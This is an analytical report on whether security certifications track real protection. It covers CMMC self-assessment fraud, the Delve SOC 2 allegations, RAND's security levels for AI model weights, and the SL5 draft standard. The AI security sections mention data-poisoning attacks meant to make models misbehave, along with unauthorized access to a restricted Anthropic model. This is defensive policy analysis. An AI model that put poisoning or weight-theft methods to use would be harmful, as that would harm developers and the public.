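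### How often scores are false

The settlements, like the famous breaches at certified firms, are a handful of bad cases. Whistleblowers inside the companies brought the MORSECORP, ILC and Illumina cases to the government's attention, and the one at ILC was its former director of cybersecurity. A firm whose staff are loyal, or don't know the requirements, could report an equally false score and never be sued.

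The whistleblowers received $851,000 in the MORSECORP case, $2.35 million in the ILC case and $1.9 million in the Illumina case, or between 18 and 20 per cent of each settlement. Unlike an assessor hired by the firm, an employee may earn a large reward by reporting that a control is missing. The employee also knows which answers the firm prepared for the assessor.

The Defense Department is well placed to estimate the typical gap between contractors' own scores and the government's. DCMA's *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* explains that DIBCAC checks contractors against the same NIST requirements they score themselves on. A presentation from the centre, also titled *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022), covered the top ten failed requirements and updated scores. The department should have both scores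 for each firm the centre has visited. The average difference would still mislead if the centre mostly visits firms it already suspects, or those with the most sensitive work. A random sample would avoid this problem, and 400 firms would be enough to estimate the share of false scores to within about 5 percentage points.

In a survey reported by MeriTalk, 63 per cent of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. Of those assessed, 97 per cent had used an advisory firm or managed services provider to prepare. A firm is unlikely to pay for an assessment before it expects to pass, so up to 37 per cent of these firms misjudged their own compliance even with professional help. The share is probably higher among firms that haven't yet booked an assessment. However, some firms may have failed because of missing documents rather than missing controls,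 and the results are self-reported.

Another survey, by CyberSheath, found that contractors' self-assessment scores reached a record high while their confidence in the accuracy of those scores fell by 24 percentage points, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Contractors may have raised their scores to stay eligible for contracts without doing all the work. Or they may have read the requirements more carefully as outside assessments approached, and become more doubtful without becoming less honest. The finding deserves some caution because CyberSheath sells compliance services to contractors and benefits if they doubt their own assessments.

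### The phase that did not begin

CMMC Phase 2 would have made outside Level 2 assessments a regular condition of contracts from 10 November 2026, but the Defense Department announced on 13 July that it was suspending the phase, then gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. On 3 September, before the review was over, the department ordered contracting officers to remove outside assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified about the programme in Congress (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

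Contractors must still meet the NIST requirements, assess themselves and report cyber incidents, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. The department says it will enforce the requirements through self-assessments and selected government assessments. So for most contractors it is again relying on self-assessments like the one MORSECORP submitted in 2021.

The effect on small businesses was the main reason for the pause, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for small firms that need an outside assessment and about $388,600 for those that may assess themselves. If the two figures are comparable, outside assessment accounts for about $205,000, roughly a third of the total. A firm would spend the rest even without an outside assessment,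 largely on controls and documents that its contracts may have required for years.

The department asked the public about the costs of compliance, and internal summaries covered 997 of the responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents frequently mentioned software licences, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a vendor's account of reporting by Federal News Network. Some also complained about assessors' fees. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said more than half of the respondents favoured pausing CMMC and reforming it in some way.

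An outside assessment should cost much less for a firm that already has every control than for one that has only claimed to have them. Some of the complaints about cost may therefore come from firms facing the cost of the NIST requirements for the first time. But honest firms also have to spend money preparing for an assessor, so this doesn't explain every complaint. The head of one five-person company told Congress he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any necessary fixes. That could easily exceed the profit a company of that size makes on its defence work.

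Costs like these also make a false self-assessment tempting. Suppose a small firm could save the whole $388,600 by reporting a score it hadn't earned. If the only penalty were a settlement as large as MORSECORP's, lying would save money on average unless the chance of such a settlement were more than about 8 per cent. Legal fees and lost contracts would add to the penalty, but a firm that doubts anyone will check may not worry about those either.

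In March 2026, GAO reported that the department had covered most elements of a good implementation plan, such as goals, responsibilities and milestones, but had not identified all the outside factors that could derail the programme or decided how to handle them. Mondaq's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report* lists three risks: too few assessors, small contractors leaving the defence market, and changes in security standards that force changes to the programme.

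The shortage of assessors could affect the quality of certificates as well as their number. If all 80,000 contractors needed an outside assessment every three years, assessors would have to complete nearly 27,000 a year. Overworked assessors might check less thoroughly. But they would have less reason to please their clients, because a client who didn't like the result would struggle to find another assessor. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

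Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October 2026. Hive Systems mentions more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards, and new deadlines for closing gaps. Another option is to restart Phase 2 in a narrower form. The department had not approved any of these options when they became public.

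Firms continue to seek outside certification in the meantime, partly because large contractors demand it from their suppliers. MeriTalk reports that in a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, whose staff include CMMC assessors, only 10.6 per cent of subcontractors said the companies they supply had paused their CMMC requirements. About 78 per cent of all respondents either held an outside Level 2 certificate or were working towards one. The survey combines these two groups, so it doesn't show how many firms are certified.

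### Honest tests of the wrong things

Davies has defended the pause on broader grounds than cost. At a conference in September 2026, she said that "compliance doesn't equal security", described compliance as a check at one point in time, and said that CMMC did not address "how to build cyber resilience for a manufacturing line". Many defence contractors are manufacturers, but under the CMMC rule an assessor reviews only the security plan for factory and test equipment and doesn't test the machines themselves. An attacker who wants to halt production could target those machines, so even an accurate certificate would be a poor guide to whether the contractor can keep delivering parts.

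This criticism concerns what CMMC tests rather than who does the testing, so the pause doesn't resolve it. Contractors still have to meet the same 110 requirements and now assess themselves against them. Davies's point about timing also applies to self-assessments, which describe a single date. A defender of the pause could reply that paying $205,000 to verify compliance with a list that needs revision makes little sense. That is reasonable if the revision comes soon and the list omits what matters most. But the NIST requirements are meant to protect information, not to keep production lines running, so the omission of factory equipment matters mainly where the equipment holds designs or connects to systems that do.

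The government can also cause assessments to cover the wrong information by mismarking documents. At the November hearing, contractors complained that officials mark documents as sensitive unnecessarily or inconsistently. A firm may then have to protect an entire package of data, and every system that handles it, when only a small part is sensitive. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a manufacturer in Georgia, said her company can't simply remove the sensitive details because suppliers who do specialized work such as heat treatment need the full drawings. Missing markings could also reduce protection, because a contractor has no reason to include a system in the assessment if the sensitive documents it stores are unmarked.

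### The Delve allegations

In the defence cases, contractors misreported their own compliance. The dispute over Delve also concerns the auditors. Delve is an American startup that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other security certificates. In July 2025 it raised $32 million from investors led by Insight Partners.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of clients. In *Delve* (2026), DeepDelver claims to work for a company that used the service and to have written the article with users at other clients. They began comparing notes after clients were told by email that Delve had exposed their confidential audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. According to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), the accusers say that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, differing only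 in the client's name, logo and signature.

DeepDelver makes three main allegations:

- Delve supplied ready-made evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place and a standard list of ten risks, which clients could accept with a click.
- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and the audit firms signed them without independent checks.
- Clients could publish a web page listing their security measures before they had done any work. DeepDelver's employer allegedly advertised a penetration test when it had run only a vulnerability scan.

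Delve called the accusations misleading and said they contained many inaccuracies. It said it does not issue compliance reports, and that its software collects information and makes it available to independent, accredited auditors, whom clients are free to choose. It said it also offers templates to help clients document their processes. Insight Partners removed an article praising Delve from its website, and Delve disabled the button for booking a demonstration. Neither step shows that the allegations are true, since accused companies and their investors often prefer to say less.

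The similarity of the reports is suggestive but not conclusive. Some repetition is normal, because every SOC 2 auditor works from the same criteria and Delve's clients used its templates. The description of each company's system and the auditor's results should differ much more. If hundreds of companies really had the same description and results, the auditors probably did little testing. To settle the matter, someone would have to retest the controls at a random sample of the clients. An inspector can check in an afternoon, for example, whether every laptop has disk encryption. DeepDelver says that a few of the employer's laptops lacked it and that Delve still approved the company under HIPAA.

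Identical good news is suspicious too. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's commentary, advises buyers to be wary when reports on dozens or hundreds of organizations all record no incidents. Suppose 200 companies each had a 3 per cent chance of a reportable incident during the audit period. The chance that none of them had one would be

0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 400. Small startups may have a lower risk than that and may miss many of their incidents, so a clean record would not prove fraud. But it would suggest that somebody should ask how the auditors looked for incidents.

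If DeepDelver's account is accurate, Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually offered it for $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. That is probably too little for proper testing, just as the audit fees in Gujarat were too low for proper audits.

DeepDelver writes that the employer knowingly adopted policies that misdescribed its security, because nobody had time to rewrite them. If that is true, the employer made false claims before any auditor saw them, then used the resulting web page to win business. That is also a reason to read the article with some care, since its author is an unhappy customer with an interest in presenting the employer as the victim.

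The rules of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, already forbid what DeepDelver alleges. Auditors must be independent of the company they audit, may not take over its management's responsibilities, and must base their opinion on their own judgment of the evidence. If the allegations are true, the profession's problem is enforcement rather than a gap in its standards.

Enforcement is difficult partly because hardly anyone sees more than a few reports. SOC 2 reports aren't public, so each customer of a Delve client would have received one plausible document and had nothing to compare it with. The similarity between the reports became visible only when hundreds of them leaked together. A large bank that collects SOC 2 reports from its suppliers, or a regulator that can request them from audit firms, could use ordinary software to look for copied text.

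According to the Mondaq commentary, such practices are probably not the norm, but there's no way to tell how widespread they are. The commentary recommends that buyers ask what the report covers, when the auditor did the tests, what has changed since, and how independent the auditor was. These questions are useful for an honest report with a narrow scope or an old date, but less so for a fabricated one, because whoever invented the test results can also invent the dates.

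### What an outside assessor can correct

The next example shows how much honest outside testing could improve prediction. Of 1,000 hypothetical firms, 400 have a certain set of controls and a 2 per cent yearly risk of a breach. The other 600 lack the controls and have a 7 per cent risk, but half of them claim to have the controls. In the last row, the controls make no difference and all 1,000 firms have a 5 per cent risk.

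| Which firms count as compliant | Number | Breach rate among them | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that claim to have the controls | 700 | 4.1% | 0.59 |
| Those that pass an assessor who rejects no false claims | 700 | 4.1% | 0.59 |
| Those that pass an assessor who rejects 80% of false claims | 460 | 2.7% | 0.38 |
| Those that pass an assessor who rejects every false claim | 400 | 2.0% | 0.29 |
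| The same, but the controls don't affect breaches | 400 | 5.0% | 1.00 |

A competent outside assessor can therefore correct a firm's false claims. MORSECORP's score is the clearest example, because even a brief visit should have revealed that the company lacked about half or more of the required controls. If the assessor tests nothing, the certificate predicts breaches no better than the firm's own claims, though customers who trust it may believe otherwise.

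Adding an outside assessment doesn't fix the problem of outside assessors testing poorly. Someone independent of the client has to check the assessors' work. Under CMMC, the Defense Department's own assessors can in principle do this, but how well it works depends on how many certified firms they visit. With SOC 2, a firm's customers usually have only the report to rely on.

Honest assessments and re-checks won't help if the controls themselves don't reduce breaches, and the only way to find out is to compare breaches at certified and uncertified firms. The Defense Department is unusually well placed to do this because its contracts require firms to report cyber incidents whether or not they are certified. It could match those reports with its records of which firms were certified on the day of the intrusion. The comparison would still miss incidents that firms never detected.

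Because of the pause, whether a subcontractor gets certified now depends partly on which company it supplies, and less on how careful it is. In Redspin's survey, 23.3 per cent of the large contractors that hire others were relaxing the Phase 2 requirement for their subcontractors, and 39.5 per cent were still deciding. If subcontractors whose customers kept the requirement later report fewer breaches than similar ones whose customers dropped it, certification would be a plausible cause.

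## Security levels proposed for AI developers

The certificates discussed so far mostly concern personal records, card data and defence information. AI developers also have to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, proposes five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should prevent from stealing the weights.

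### Why weights are worth stealing

RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of that spending and of the data and research behind the model. Running the stolen model requires only its architecture (the structure it had before training) and some computing power. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

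Developers can monitor and restrict how customers use a model hosted on the developers' servers, but they cannot control or recover a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Model weights are easier to guard than many other secrets in one respect, their size. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with them don't need to copy them. If hardware limited the traffic leaving the servers that hold a 2-terabyte model to 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days of uninterrupted transfer to copy the weights over the network. At 10 kilobytes a second, it would take more than six years. Some experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

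### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and reviewed published attacks. It then listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They include exploiting unpatched software, bribing employees, placing a spy among job candidates and taking over the site by military force. RAND included a method if it found evidence that somebody had used the method successfully, if most of the experts who commented considered it likely, or if several experts reported real cases that were not public.

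The experts scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, repeat the definitions of these classes, which correspond to the five levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget of up to |
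|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with significant access | $1 million for the outside group |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, one year, with state resources | $10 million |
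| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of measures that a developer would probably need. It generally put each measure at the lowest level where attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the other two, so a developer needs specific defences against them only at the top two levels. RAND then adjusted the lists in further consultations with experts, partly so that other defences would remain if one failed. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

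The benchmarks rest on expert judgment rather than on a comparison of breach rates. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On stopping the most capable attackers, their opinions ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also agreed more easily on which measures to list than on which ones contributed most to security. Public breach records couldn't have settled these disagreements, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

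### What SL1, SL3 and SL5 require

SL1 is close to ordinary good practice. The developer uses two-factor login, updates its software fairly often, logs access to sensitive data and gives new staff basic security training. It can rely on commercial security products and on the physical security of a cloud provider's data centres, and it reviews its own defences. RAND considers this sufficient against only the most trivial attackers. SL2 adds outside reviews and keeps weights on servers instead of employees' own machines, but it doesn't address insiders, one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

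At SL3, employees can use the weights only through a software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The developer keeps the weights in central storage, searches the premises for unauthorized devices, runs a programme to detect disloyal insiders and sets traps for intruders. It also pays an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives the team access to their design and code. Two independent layers of security must protect the weights, so that one failure doesn't expose them.

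SL3 also requires the measures in NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent. These are the 110 requirements that a Level 2 CMMC certificate covers, and together they are one item on RAND's SL3 list. RAND expected developers to add the CMMC Level 3 measures later.

At SL5, the developer stores weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies in production use. Nobody enters the storage area unsupervised. Protection has to match what the US government requires for top-secret intelligence and include eight independent layers of security. The model takes the same time to answer every query, so an attacker can't learn anything from response times. The developer provides personal protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material.

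RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and developers would probably need help from the national security agencies. RAND also defined SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

### The draft standard for SL5

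The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with AI developers, data centre operators and government security specialists. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a preliminary draft published in March and updated in June, contains 43 controls in 10 families.

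The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. This means that it keeps the catalogue's wording and adds guidance and specific values for AI developers. It doesn't yet cover everything SL5 needs. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), who wrote it, started with facilities, hardware and workforce because developers can't arrange these at short notice:

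- **Facilities.** Every system with network access to the protected models has to be in a hardened area built to rules for rooms where US officials handle intelligence secrets. Windows are prohibited unless safety codes require them, shielding blocks radio signals, and people enter through two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind them.
- **Hardware.** AI chips need to protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer they are installed in. The draft notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some of this protection. Chip makers need years to add such features.
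- **Workforce.** Staff fall into five tiers, with stricter background checks and monitoring at each. Only people in the top tier may enter the hardened areas unescorted, and two authorized people must always be present.

The weights stay in smaller enclaves inside the isolated network, each in a single building. A physical limit on outgoing traffic would slow theft even if other defences failed. Staff have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The enclaves run only tested and signed code, and nobody may write code interactively inside them.

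These rules would suit a company that uses its best models mainly for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, and the isolated network supports training and internal use. A developer that sells access to the same model over the internet would still need a way to protect the copies that customers use.

Under the draft, developers decide which models need SL5 protection and set their own values for controls where the draft gives no specific value. The company's chief security officer or site security manager also acts as the authority that accredits the facility, which would be a self-assessment in CMMC terms.

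### Security for research know-how

An intruder who can't copy the weights may be able to steal the methods used to make them. In July 2026, RAND extended its security levels to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen insights could save a rival years of work if it had the chips and engineers to use them.

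Insights are much harder to contain than weights, because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A limit of 10 kilobytes a second does not stop a thief who needs only a few lines of code, and an employee can give away a method in a short conversation. The 2026 report lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, such as looking over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of former employees. Even amateurs can use some of the 44, including exploiting misconfigured systems and exposed passwords.

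The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know everything. At the second insight level, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal compartments, each with its own access list. The fourth includes planting false information to trace leaks and requiring staff to report certain relationships. At the fifth, staff can't work on insights remotely, and the measures include on-site living quarters.

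The new report calls the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and the new ones ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. A developer may reasonably aim for a different level on each scale, such as WSL4 and ISL2. A claim to have reached "level 4" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer also says whether it applies to weights or insights.

### An outcome and a checklist

"SL3" can refer to an outcome or a checklist. RAND defines it as security that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing the weights. The benchmark is a checklist of measures that experts believe would achieve this. A developer could complete the checklist and still lose its weights because it configured something badly or because the experts overlooked a method of attack. It could also achieve the outcome without completing the checklist, by replacing some of the measures with others that work equally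 well. RAND says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

An auditor can verify most of the checklist, including whether two people have to approve access to the weights and whether any copies exist outside the central storage. Some items need more judgment, such as whether two layers of security are independent. An auditor can check who belongs to each compartment for insights, but not what researchers say about those insights in private conversations.

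An auditor can't verify the outcome in the same way, and can at best hire people to attack the system. This is realistic at the lower levels. SL2 is defined by an attacker who is one capable person with a few weeks and $10,000. Testing SL3 requires ten professionals for several months, plus a test of what an insider could do. No private auditor can assemble the SL5 attacker, which has a thousand people, $1 billion and methods the public doesn't know about.

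Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's original report, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that American intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every three months. They would use secret software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Such exercises would come closer than any commercial audit to testing whether the defenses stop an attack, but even these agencies would be unlikely to spend $1 billion and several years on a test. Other states may have methods that the American agencies don't know about.

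A failed attack is also weaker evidence than it seems. RAND doesn't put a number on "likely", so suppose it means that the system stops more than 80 per cent of attacks by the relevant class. A system that stops exactly 80 per cent, and so just misses this standard, would survive a single test four times out of five. To rule it out with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need 14 independent attempts in a row to fail, because

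0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055 and 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

If each attempt used the full budget in the definition, the tests would cost $140,000 at SL2, $14 million at SL3, $140 million at SL4 and $14 billion at SL5. A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. If one person with $10,000 gets to the weights, the developer's claim to SL3 is almost certainly wrong.

The outcome also applies to a single operation rather than a year of them. RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, spread over many targets. If a developer faces 20 of these and its system has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent. A developer could therefore meet the definition of SL4 and still have its weights stolen.

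A developer can satisfy one of the controls in the SL5 draft without achieving its purpose. The control requires developers to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on their models, such as training examples planted to make a model misbehave later. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best screening available is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so the draft also tells developers to isolate incoming data and invest in better detection. Even if an auditor confirmed that a developer does all this, a capable state might still get malicious data through. The draft's background checks raise a similar problem, because nobody knows whether a private company can vet staff well enough without the government's help.

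### What developers hold and claim today

AI developers already have some of the certificates described earlier. Anthropic lists ISO 27001, ISO 42001, and SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports for its commercial products. ISO 42001 is a standard for managing AI systems responsibly, which covers much more than security. Schellman, an accredited certification body, issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate, and the Cloud Security Alliance's industry registry also records it in *Listings for Anthropic, PBC*.

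OpenAI reports ISO 27001 certification for the management systems behind its API (which other companies use to access its models) and two versions of ChatGPT for organizations. An auditor has also given it a Type 2 SOC 2 report on its API and business products. For ISO 42001, OpenAI says that it "maintains" a management system, which doesn't necessarily mean that an outsider certified it. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products each audit covers, but only customers with an account can read the latest SOC 2 report.

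These descriptions of scope refer to products that customers buy. A server that answers customers' queries needs access to a model's weights, so the audits may well cover some of the systems that protect weights. The descriptions don't mention the clusters where the companies train new models or the systems where they store unreleased ones, which may hold the weights a state most wants to steal. The full audit reports might show whether the audits covered those systems.

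The audits also aren't designed to show that a particular attacker would fail. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors, as a first step on audit policy, to confirm that the company has policies for model assurance and tracks their versions. This check is sensible, but a company could pass it even if criminals were stealing its model weights.

Developers make claims closer to RAND's levels in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company will take once its models can cause serious harm. Some define the necessary security by the attackers it should stop. Nevo criticized two of the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind planned to raise its security only to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would leave the weights exposed to insiders and organized criminals. OpenAI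 made no commitment to specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both were plans for future models, so they don't show how secure either company was.

No developer appears to hold an outside certificate for any of the five levels, and no established scheme offers one. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this doesn't mean that they endorse all of it or that their companies meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at the leading developers falls short of SL5. The institute hosts the task force, so it has an interest in showing that more work is needed, but RAND reached the same conclusion in 2024.

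### Who could audit them

For now, developers mostly choose their own auditors, as other companies do. Governments could create other routes.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission can evaluate these models for compliance, and can appoint independent experts to do so. As under the new system in Gujarat, the developer wouldn't choose its own examiner. But the Act mainly describes access to the model through its API or source code, which is little help in inspecting a data centre's locks and guards.

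A voluntary code of practice accompanies the Act. Developers who sign it name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then adopt measures to stop them. The code resembles RAND's levels in combining an outcome with a checklist, and its minimum is somewhere around SL3. But it lacks RAND's common scale for comparing developers' goals.

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and sets rules for their conduct. A register could help customers or officials find out who conducted an audit and whether others have complained about them. But enrolment wouldn't show that an auditor can test defences against a foreign intelligence service.

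An audit under Illinois's SB 315 would be stronger or weaker evidence of security depending on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework can confirm that it kept a promise to reach SL2, but has no basis for objecting that SL2 was too low. SOC 2 examinations have the same limitation.

Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can presumably replace the auditor or withdraw. The accord could still produce useful evidence if auditors examine how the companies protect their model weights and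 publish what they find.

Qualified auditors may be scarce under any of these arrangements. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies, and most people with that experience have probably worked for one. An accounting firm that writes SOC 2 reports would have to hire such people or leave audits at the upper levels to the government.

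## Whether a certified level would track protection at AI developers

A certified security level would track protection if developers at SL4 had their model weights stolen less often than developers at SL2. Nobody can test this yet, because no developer appears to hold such a certificate. The evidence on ordinary certificates is partly relevant, but most of it comes from common attacks on large numbers of firms. The upper levels concern a few companies facing states that can study their defences and adapt.

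### What carries over from ordinary certificates

Findings about firms and their assessors carry over best to AI developers, because they don't depend on who the attacker is. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own assessor gives that assessor the same incentive to be lenient as the plants in Gujarat did. It can have only a narrow part of its systems certified, as SK Telecom did, or let controls lapse after the assessment, as many firms that handle card data do. A self-reported level could be as wrong as MORSECORP's score.

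Estimates of how much safer certified firms are apply poorly to AI developers. The 92 per cent gap in insurance claims under Cyber Essentials concerns small firms, and most of their attackers probably want any easy victim. Such attackers try a few simple methods and switch to another firm if those fail. A state that wants a particular model has no other target, because only its developer has the weights.

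Suppose a company has ten ways in and certification closes nine of them. An opportunist who tries one at random and then gives up will succeed a tenth as often as before, but an attacker with time to try all ten will still get in. The relative risk of a breach with certification is 0.1 for the first attacker and 1 for the second. Real defences also slow attackers down and make them easier to notice, so certification should give some protection even against a state, but insurance claims can't show how much.

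The evidence is also thin on attacks through people. Experts surveyed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues about ways to steal research know-how rated spying through human contacts, and other methods that exploit weaknesses in a developer's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. The Cyber Essentials controls do little against such methods, and the 2015 study of those controls excluded these attacks.

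So the ordinary evidence is most useful for SL1 and SL2 and least useful for SL4 and SL5, where a government would presumably most want reassurance.

A certificate is also less necessary as a signal when there are so few firms. A government concerned with ten developers could examine each of them, while an insurer with 10,000 customers needs a cheap way to tell which are careful.

### Too few developers to compare

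Suppose that uncertified developers have a 10 per cent yearly risk of a breach and certified ones have a 5 per cent risk. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

firm-years in each group, a firm-year being one firm observed for one year. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent.

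There are perhaps ten frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The last column of the table assumes that five are certified and five are not.

| Yearly breach rates, uncertified and certified | Firm-years needed in each group | Length of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 29 | 6 years |
| 20% and 10% | 196 | 39 years |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 86 years |
| 10% and 5%, if developers discover only a quarter of breaches | 1,840 | 368 years |

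A shorter study could easily mislead. If certified developers had half the risk of uncertified ones, then over ten years the uncertified group would have five breaches on average and the certified group two or three. But about 22 per cent of the time, the certified group would have at least as many breaches as the uncertified group.

These figures are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that every firm-year is independent. Ten years of data from one company are less informative than one year from each of ten companies, since the company may keep the same managers and systems throughout. Several developers may share a supplier, so a single intrusion could affect them all. If a government required the certificate, all ten developers might obtain it, leaving no uncertified developers to compare them with.

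Counting only stolen weights would leave even less data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It presumably doesn't count the one or two leaks that RAND lists as thefts. Alper's Reuters article from the autumn of 2026, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, mentions only a few known cases.

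This does not show that the weights are safe. Ten developers over three years make 30 firm-years. Even if every theft became public, a yearly theft rate of 9.5 per cent would leave about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in that time, because 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. If only a quarter of thefts became public, a yearly rate of 38 per cent would give the same chance. The share could well be that low, because a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and a state has good reason to keep its success secret.

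Attempted thefts should be more common than successful ones. Alper reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights. He also asked what they do to prevent such theft. The answers could be useful, especially if the companies reported how far each attacker got. But, as in the Israeli survey, a company with better monitoring may report more attempts, and companies may disagree about what counts as an attempt.

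### Security incidents in 2025 and 2026

Most known incidents at AI companies involved something other than stolen weights. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

In April 2026, news outlets reported that unauthorized users were using Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, says they relied on a contractor whom Anthropic had authorized to evaluate its models for another company. They guessed the model's online location, partly from details exposed in a breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company. Attackers had entered Mercor through an open-source software tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *How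 a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A certificate for Anthropic's own systems might not have covered the contractor, Mercor or the software tool.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. The users reportedly ran the model but didn't copy its weights, so a certificate against weight theft could have remained accurate. The incident doesn't show that Anthropic's existing audits failed either, because it's unclear from their published descriptions whether the contractor's environment was in scope.

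Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two breaches at Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In October, a criminal group stole billing information and access credentials. Later that month, intruders broke into a cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they obtained datasets and other AI-related data. Judging whether certification failed here would require knowing which certificates Fireworks and its provider held and what those covered.

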